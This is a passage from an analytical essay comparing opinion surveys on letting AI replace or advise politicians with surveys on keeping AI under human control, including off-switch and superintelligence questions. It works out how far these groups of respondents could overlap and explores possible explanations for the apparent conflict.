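| White voters | 33 |
| Black voters | 49 |
| Hispanic voters | 59 |
| Conservatives | 55 |
| Moderates | 45 |
| Liberals | 28 |
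| Strongly approve of President Trump | 57 |
| Strongly disapprove of President Trump | 24 |

Among voters who strongly approved of Trump, 39 percent strongly supported AI authority, compared with 18 percent of those who somewhat approved. "Strongly approve" and "strongly support" were the first options on their lists, so people who always click the first answer could have produced this pattern. Real enthusiasm among Trump's strongest supporters could also explain it, and the published results aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

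The 41 percent figure can't be applied to all voters because support drops quickly with age. If support among people aged 40 and over were 27 percent, as it is among those aged 35 to 39, and voters under 40 made up a third of the electorate, overall support would be about 32 percent. It would be lower if support kept falling with age.

In Round 9 of the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogues, answers depended heavily on whether the question was about AI's ability or its authority. While 36.6 percent of respondents thought AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, only 3.7 percent would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

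Few participants (8.4 percent) wanted to hand community decisions to a human either. The most popular answer, at 49.7 percent, was for AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. Many of the people who rate AI above their representatives may want more say, with AI as an adviser. But community decisions are smaller and more local than national ones, so some of these people might still accept a representative for defense or taxation.

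A somewhat larger share, 28 percent of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 dialogues, thought an AI system should overrule existing rules or authorities when it calculates that this would lead to a better outcome. The question was worded as if the AI's calculation would be right, and it didn't specify whether the authority was a parliament or a minor local office.

### Three surveys about deciding and helping

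Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) describes a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, whom Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew asked half of them (2,505 people) how much of a role AI should play in making decisions about how to govern the country, without mentioning unpopular politicians or a promise to serve the respondent. Four percent chose a big role, 23 percent a small role and 60 percent no role at all, while 13 percent were not sure.

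Anyone who wants AI to replace most lawmakers would presumably choose a big role, yet Pew's 4 percent is about a tenth of Heartland's 41 percent. Age can't explain the difference. Adults under 40 make up more than a third of American adults, so even if all of Pew's 4 percent were under 40, they would be only about 11 percent of that age group. Most of the gap must come from the wording of Heartland's question, its sample or both.

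Most of Pew's respondents accepted some AI in government, with 70 percent wanting it to play a big or small role in searching for fraud in benefits claims. But 71 percent would feel less favorable toward a candidate who had used AI to write a speech they liked, and 3 percent would feel more favorable. Thirteen percent thought they would one day trust AI to make important decisions for them, the same as in August 2024. Over those ten months, the share who ruled this out fell from 63 to 54 percent, and the share who were not sure rose from 23 to 33 percent.

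In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked similar questions in Britain and Japan, using the online panels of YouGov and Rakuten Insight. For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), respondents rated their support for two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The results cover 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents who answered every question used in the analysis.

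| Proposal | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents chose 1 for AI or robots taking decisions. The average was only 1.40, so no more than about 10 percent can have chosen 4 or 5. The word "robots" may have put some people off. Excluding people who didn't know also changes the result, although it probably removed few firm supporters.

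Britons didn't much like AI as an assistant either, with almost half choosing 1. A YouGov (2024) poll of 4,177 British adults mixed assistance with replacement. Respondents read about a candidate for mayor in Wyoming who promised to leave all his decisions to an AI bot, and were then asked whether it is a good idea for elected leaders to use AI to *help* with decisions. The published percentages (2, 8, 19, 54 and 17) appear to run from a very good idea to a very bad one, with "don't know" last. If so, 73 percent called such help a bad idea and 10 percent a good one, but some respondents were probably judging the candidate's plan instead.

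### Distrust of politicians as the explanation

The organizations that reported the highest support give similar explanations for it. Diego Rubio, who ran IE's center in 2019, thought the preference for AI "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians." In 2021 his colleague Oscar Jonsson pointed to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy and asked how many people know their MP, NBC Washington reported. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute told The Washington Times in 2025 that young voters overwhelmingly believe the system is failing them.

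Some of the data fits the idea that people prefer AI because they distrust politicians. When IE asked in 2021 what would most improve people's belief in democracy, Europeans and Americans ranked an end to corruption first. People who think politicians are corrupt might prefer an algorithm because it can't benefit from a bribe. CIP found low trust in elected officials, and in its Round 9, 48.7 percent said a main reason they lack a say in community decisions is the feeling that their view wouldn't change anything. The Spectator's poll fits best, since the people most hostile to the prime minister were the most likely to prefer AI.

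To test whether distrust of politicians explains support for replacing them with AI, a survey has to measure both attitudes in the same people. IE University broke down the 2021 answers by country and age, but not by trust in politicians. So although distrust is common, the results don't show whether distrustful people are the ones who want AI.

Pickering and colleagues tested whether distrust of government drives support for AI or robots taking decisions. They measured trust in government on a seven-point scale and estimated how much support changed with each extra point, holding constant age, sex, education, general trust in people, willingness to take risks and left–right position. If distrust drove support, the estimate would be negative. In Britain it was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In Japan it was 0.05 and statistically significant, so Japanese people who trusted the government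 more were slightly more supportive of AI taking decisions. The estimated difference in support between Japanese respondents with the lowest and highest trust was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

Attitudes to AI itself predicted support better. In both countries, people who found AI beneficial or felt they knew how it could help them were more supportive, and people who were scared of it were less supportive. Adding these attitudes to the British equation raised the share of variation it explained from 5 percent to only 13 percent.

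Other comparisons also suggest that support for AI politicians does not simply rise with distrust of human ones. The Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, found that only 34 percent of people were confident that MPs act in the public interest, yet the British were the most opposed to giving AI seats in parliament of the nine European publics surveyed in 2021. China had the highest support, although surveys there usually find high trust in the government (respondents may not feel free to answer otherwise). In Heartland's poll, young voters who strongly disapproved of the president were less than half as likely to want to give AI authority as those who strongly approved, possibly because they feared that his administration would choose the system.

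Distrust of politicians probably has more influence on whether people say AI would do better than them than on whether people support letting AI take their decisions. Someone fed up with politicians can vent to a pollster without consequence. Older Britons show the difference most clearly. Pickering and colleagues found them less willing than younger ones to let AI take decisions for politicians, but in The Spectator's poll they were the age group most likely to prefer AI to Starmer.

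### Which wordings produce a majority

In most surveys, a minority of respondents support replacing politicians with AI, ranging from very few to nearly half. The table lists the main questions from least to most support, in percent.

| Question | Respondents | For AI | Against AI, or for politicians | In between or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plays a big role in governing decisions, Pew Research Center | U.S. adults, 2025 | 4 | 60 for no role | 36 |
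| AI or robots take decisions for politicians, Pickering and colleagues | UK adults, 2024 | at most about 10 | nearly 80 reject outright | the rest |
| AI makes important national decisions, IE University | Europeans, 2019 | 25 | — | — |
| AI could decide better than representatives, Collective Intelligence Project | 69 countries, Round 9 | 37 | — | — |
| AI controls most policy, Rasmussen Reports | U.S. likely voters under 40, 2025 | 41 | 49 | 10 |
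| AI would run the country better than Starmer, Steerpike | UK adults | 49 | 51 | none reported |
| AI gets some MPs' seats, IE University | nine European countries, 2021 | 51 | 49 | not offered |
| AI gets some MPs' seats, IE University | China, 2021 | 75 | 25 | not offered |

The fairest comparison is within Britain, where pollsters have used four of these wordings. About a third of Britons preferred AI for important decisions in 2019, 31 percent favored giving seats to AI in 2021, at most about 10 percent supported AI taking decisions for politicians in 2024, and 49 percent thought AI would do better than Starmer in 2025. Opinion about AI surely shifted after ChatGPT came out, but it is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds and then risen fivefold within a year.

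Only IE's 2021 question found national majorities in favor. The majorities were clear in Spain, Italy and China, but chance could explain the margins in Estonia, Poland and France. IE asked about giving AI only part of a parliament, promised that the AI would serve the respondent, included a cut in the number of politicians, and gave no "don't know" option. Heartland found majorities among some groups, such as voters aged 25 to 29, after telling respondents that many Americans are unhappy with their politicians. CIP's 58 percent majority was for trusting chatbots. When CIP asked who should make community decisions, almost nobody chose the AI.

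## Whether the two sets of answers conflict

Most people in these polls want AI kept under human control, and a sizable minority like the idea of AI taking over some of politicians' work. No published survey seems to have asked the same people about both an off switch (or a limit on superintelligence) and AI in place of politicians, so nobody knows how many hold both views. The percentages from separate polls set some limits on the overlap, and a few surveys include similar enough questions to test possible explanations.

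### How large the overlap would have to be

The smallest possible overlap between two shares of one population is their sum minus 100 (or zero if the sum is below 100), and the largest is the smaller share. If the 86 percent of American voters who want an off switch and the 25 percent of Europeans who preferred AI to make important national decisions were shares of a single population, between 11 percent (86 + 25 − 100) and 25 percent of it would hold both views. If the second share were instead the 51 percent who favored giving AI some seats in parliament, the overlap would be between 37 and 51 percent.

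This comparison is only illustrative, because the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) interviewed American likely voters in June 2026, while IE University surveyed Europeans in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

Two polls of young Americans are a closer match. In AIPI's poll, 74 percent of likely voters aged 18 to 34 wanted an off switch. Seven months earlier, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters under 40 about giving AI control of most public policy. Averaging its three age groups from 18 to 34 gives about 45 percent in favor. If both polls reached the same kind of young voter, at least 19 percent would hold both views, though chance could move that figure by about 9 points either way.

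The table gives the range for several pairs of figures, all in percent.

| Want an off switch | Would give AI political power | At least this many hold both views | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 (likely voters) | 4 (a big role in governing, U.S. adults) | 0 | 4 |
| 86 | 25 (important decisions, Europeans, 2019) | 11 | 25 |
| 86 | 51 (some seats, Europeans, 2021) | 37 | 51 |
| 75 (after a discount for acquiescence) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
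| 75 | 51 | 26 | 51 |
| 74 (aged 18–34) | 45 (most policy, aged 18–34) | 19 | 45 |

Acquiescence may have added 11 points to support on a similar question about slowing AI. Discounting by that amount reduces the minimum overlap with the 2019 figure to zero. Acquiescence could also inflate the measured overlap, because people who say yes to everything would support both the off switch and the AI lawmaker without considering whether the two are compatible.

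People who prefer AI to politicians need not overlap as much with opponents of superhuman AI as with supporters of an off switch. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), 64 percent of adults would never allow superhuman AI or would allow it only once it is safe and controllable. The remaining 36 percent could include all of the 25 percent who preferred AI to politicians in 2019.

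### Surveys that asked one sample about related subjects

The closest thing to a direct test is the sixth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which had 1,032 participants in August 2025. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the project reports that 38 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. About eight in ten preferred AI that asks permission before acting in matters such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if it worked more slowly. At least about 18 percent must therefore have given both answers (38 + 80 − 100), which is almost half of those who rated AI above their representatives.

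However, the permission question was about personal affairs. Wanting an AI assistant to check before it pays a bill doesn't show whether someone would want an AI minister to check with voters before it raises a tax.

In CIP's ninth round, 36.6 percent of participants rated AI's decisions above their representatives', and 3.7 percent wanted AI to make community decisions for them, so at least 32.9 percent did the first but not the second. A larger group, 65.8 percent, said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, but as few as 2.4 percent of participants could be in both that group and the group that rated AI's decisions higher. Nearly everyone who rated AI's decisions higher could therefore be among those who would accept AI making some of the rules.

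IE University's 2019 survey also asked the same people about AI and politicians and about the dangers of technology. Bischof reported that 70 percent of respondents thought unchecked technological innovation could do more harm than good, and more than half worried about robots replacing jobs. Like the people who wanted politicians to curb automation, the 70 percent need not include any of the quarter who preferred AI to politicians.

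Even if the two groups overlapped completely, the answers would not contradict each other. People who fear *unchecked* technology want somebody to check it, and may not mind how much of it governments use. But if AI made the important national decisions, it would also decide how strictly to regulate AI.

### Different people may be answering

The people who want control over AI and the people who want AI to govern may be mostly different people. If so, those who fear AI should be less willing to let it replace politicians, and Pickering and colleagues found this in both Britain and Japan. Each extra point of agreement with "AI scares me" on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.08 points less support, on a five-point scale, for AI or robots taking decisions. Other things being equal, the most and least frightened respondents therefore differed by about half a point (6 × 0.08).

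That difference is modest compared with the standard deviation of British scores, which was 0.86. Fear makes people less likely to support AI taking decisions, but many other factors matter too.

If the people who oppose human control of AI were the same people who want AI in government, the two minorities should look similar in the polls. The smallest minority is the 6 percent who rejected an off switch in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), about 60 of 1,007 people. The margin of error for a group that size is at least ±13 points, too large for a detailed profile to be reliable.

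In Bryson Gillette's survey, 16 percent of respondents, about 320 people, accepted the way companies now pursue superhuman AI. Two-thirds of them were men, 39 percent were aged 18 to 34 and 22 percent worked in technology. Forty-two percent used AI every day, and 36 percent said they had advanced or expert knowledge of it. They tended to think technology companies should decide how advanced AI develops.

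The next table compares them with the young voters who would give AI control of most policy. Both columns show what percentage of the supporters belong to each group. The right-hand column is calculated from Rasmussen's support figures and the size of each group.

| | Accept superhuman AI as now pursued, Bryson Gillette | Would give AI most policy decisions, Rasmussen Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 66 | 53 |
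| College graduates | 41 | 34 |
| Republicans | 47 | 34 |
| Black respondents | 24 | 18 |

Both groups have larger shares of men, Republicans and Black respondents than the samples they came from. Rasmussen polled only people under 40, so the groups cannot be compared by age in the table, but support for AI authority in its poll was highest among respondents under 30.

The two groups differ most in education. Those who accept superhuman AI are slightly more educated than the average adult. Supporters of AI authority are less educated than Rasmussen's whole sample, in which 41 percent are college graduates. Support was 34 percent among graduates, 48 percent among people with a high school diploma and 70 percent among the 86 respondents who hadn't finished high school. Support was also higher among people who call religion very important in their lives (54 percent) than among those who call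 it not at all important (22 percent).

Pickering and colleagues found a similar pattern by education in Britain. Graduates were slightly more willing than others to let AI help members of parliament make better decisions, but less willing to let AI or robots decide in place of politicians. Some people who like AI may therefore accept powerful systems without wanting to be governed by one.

The group that wants AI to govern is also larger than the group that accepts superhuman AI. If the two populations were alike, people who accept superhuman AI could make up at most 16 points of the 25 percent in IE's 2019 survey. At least 9 points would come from people who opposed superhuman AI under current conditions or took no clear position on it. Different people giving the two answers can explain part of the apparent conflict, but not why 45 percent of young voters would give AI control of policy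 when only 26 percent did not agree with an off switch.

### People may be picturing different machines

AIPI asked about "the most powerful AI systems," just after respondents had read that people might lose control of AI. IE's 2021 question was about an algorithm that would maximize the respondent's interests. A person could reasonably picture a dangerous system in a company's laboratory when answering AIPI's question and an impartial administrator when answering IE's.

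Some people answer differently when pollsters describe a different kind of AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64 percent of adults opposed superhuman AI under current conditions. Of those opponents, 18 percent (about 12 percent of all adults) accepted expert-level AI or took an ambiguous position on it.

People also distinguish AI systems from the companies that make them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55 percent of participants in its 2025 dialogues trusted AI chatbots and about 34 percent trusted AI companies, so at least 21 percent trusted chatbots but not the companies. These participants might want an off switch to protect them from a company rather than from the AI, and they might be happy for the same AI to advise or even replace their politicians if somebody else ran it.

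But danger isn't the only reason people want limits on powerful AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 65 percent of respondents called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and just under a quarter called it a bad one. The same share, 65 percent, called concentration of power a good reason, and 66 percent said the same of human extinction and of loss of control.

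As with loss of control, the share rose with knowledge of what AI can do, from 49 percent of low scorers to 65 percent of moderate scorers and 75 percent of high scorers.

This is the closest any of the surveys about superintelligence came to asking about AI politicians. Most adults count the loss of human decision-making against superhuman AI, even when Bryson Gillette lists it separately from the loss of control. They would probably also have some objection to a superhuman AI running the country. But this doesn't show that 65 percent reject AI politicians. Respondents could see a risk as a good reason not to build superhuman AI and still favor building it for its benefits. Giving AI a few seats in parliament would also replace far less human decision-making than respondents may have had in mind.

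Concern about human decisions also extends to ordinary AI. In the Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, 40 percent of U.S. adults thought that more use of AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions, and 19 percent thought it would make them better. Pew also asked which tasks were suitable for AI, without describing a dangerous machine for any of them. Seventy-four percent wanted AI to play a role in weather forecasting, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), but 66 percent thought it should not judge whether two people could fall in love. Sixty percent wanted it to have no role in governing.

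Pew called the machine "AI" each time, so the differences must come from the tasks. Respondents seem to care a good deal about what AI would decide, however powerful they imagine it to be. The eight in ten who wanted AI to ask permission in CIP's sixth round were also thinking of everyday assistants that book appointments or move money, so people still want control when they imagine a less dangerous machine.

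### AI compared with politicians, or with people in general

Questions about AI in government often compare it with politicians, whom many respondents dislike. Questions about human control compare AI with humans in general, including scientists, judges and the respondents themselves. A voter could think that AI would do better than Congress but worse than a panel of scientists.

In September 2026, AP-NORC asked about trust in politicians to handle AI, and its results also show how far people want human control. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. About 17 percent gave another answer.

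About eight in ten of the same adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Since 39 percent trust neither party on AI, at least 19 percent must trust neither party and still want the government to make human control a priority (39 + 80 − 100). That is at least about half of those who trust neither party. Distrust of politicians evidently doesn't make most people indifferent to whether humans are in control. AP-NORC didn't ask whether any of them would prefer AI to politicians, so the poll shows only that the same person can hold the attitudes behind both answers.

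CIP's results support the idea that opinions of AI depend on whom it is compared with. In its sixth round, participants trusted family doctors most, then AI chatbots, while elected representatives, civil servants and social media platforms came last. In the ninth round, an unnamed human got more than twice as much support as AI for making community decisions, although few participants wanted either.

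People did prefer AI to humans as a source of help. In the ninth round, 47.8 percent wanted AI help with decisions about spending local taxes, and 28 percent wanted human help. More people also preferred AI help with everyday administrative decisions (45.4 to 27.2 percent), online content rules (40.9 to 22.2 percent) and local services (46.7 to 35.8 percent). Where the Collective Intelligence Project found that people favored AI, participants would still make the decision themselves.

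Distrust of government is a weaker explanation for enthusiasm about AI. In Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of countries, people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. If distrust caused the enthusiasm, the opposite should be true. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. In the United States, 44 percent trusted the country to do so and 47 percent didn't. Republicans (54 percent) were more trusting than Democrats (36 percent). Republicans were also slightly more likely than Democrats to favor AI authority in Rasmussen's poll, by 46 to 42 percent, but that may only reflect which party held the presidency.

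Some people may also think they have already lost control of government and so would lose nothing by handing it to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment, measured this sense of lost control on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average response was 4.86 to the statement "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and 5.07 to one about "anonymous forces" making decisions that affect the respondent's life. Trust in government averaged 3.01. But 49 percent wanted the government to use less AI, and only 19.3 percent wanted it to use more.

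On average, people in this experiment therefore had low trust, felt a loss of control and wanted less AI. The averages cover 3,594 responses about tax, welfare and bail, apparently three from each of 1,198 people. About four-fifths of the responses came from conditions involving AI, some of which dealt with dependence on AI or with whether people could contest its decisions. Reading about these problems could have increased both the sense of lost control and the wish for less AI, so the averages may not reflect what people think without prompting.

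### Power that people could take back

People who hold both views may want to give AI some power that they can take back. Voters already do this with politicians, whom they elect for a few years and can then replace. Giving an AI system seats in parliament would be compatible with having an off switch as long as people could remove the system.

If an AI decided national policy until people dismissed it, they could still direct, correct and stop it, but they would not make the final decisions. Whether that counts as human control depends on how broadly the term is defined. A supporter of AI politicians can consistently agree with AIPI's off-switch statement, but not with the view that people should make every final decision. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, even on a loan. Many of the people who told other pollsters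 that AI should decide national policy must therefore either have imagined some supervision or have applied a looser standard to politics.

CIP's results suggest that people accept delegation to AI more readily when they can correct the outcome. Among participants in its sixth round who used AI at work every day, 94 percent wanted a person to step in when AI makes an error. Three-quarters of participants considered automatic refunds very important when AI makes a financial mistake. CIP concludes that people may embrace AI "under recoverable conditions," meaning that they can still step in and get mistakes corrected.

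In the ninth round, 33 percent preferred an AI that quickly reaches an answer by applying existing rules over a longer in-person meeting. Only 13.5 percent would base new policy or rules on common ground identified by AI. People may be more willing to delegate when humans have already written the rules, although a quick answer also saves them from attending a meeting.

In Rasmussen Reports' poll, support for giving AI power varied little with how hard that power would be to take back. The remaining lawmakers could, at least in theory, repeal a law that gives AI control over most policy. A constitution that lets AI determine people's rights would be much harder to change, and an AI in command of the world's largest armies might be impossible to remove. Yet support for these two more drastic proposals was only 5 or 6 points lower than for control of policy. Opposition was 56 percent for both,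 compared with 49 percent for control of policy, and strong support was 15 percent, compared with 20 percent.

People who cared mainly about being able to take the power back should have reacted more strongly than that, unless they agreed by habit or didn't think about taking it back. None of the three questions mentioned that possibility.

An AI that governs would also be harder to shut down than a chatbot. Most public policy would have no one in charge until human officials took over, and the longer the AI had governed, the fewer people would know how to do the job. That alone might make a government hesitate. Neither AIPI nor FLI mentioned this problem when they asked about shutting AI down.

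A smaller group may hold conflicting views. Among CIP participants, 28 percent would let AI overrule authorities. If they came from the same population as the 86 percent who want an off switch, at least 14 percent of that population would want an off switch and also let AI overrule the people trying to use it.

A pollster could test whether support for AI politicians depends on being able to remove them. The poll would ask a sample about an AI with seats in parliament and tell a random half that members could remove it at any time by majority vote. If support were much higher in that half, many of the people who say yes to AI politicians would probably be thinking of power that can be taken back. Asking everyone about an off switch later in the same interview would directly measure how many people support both AI politicians and an off switch.
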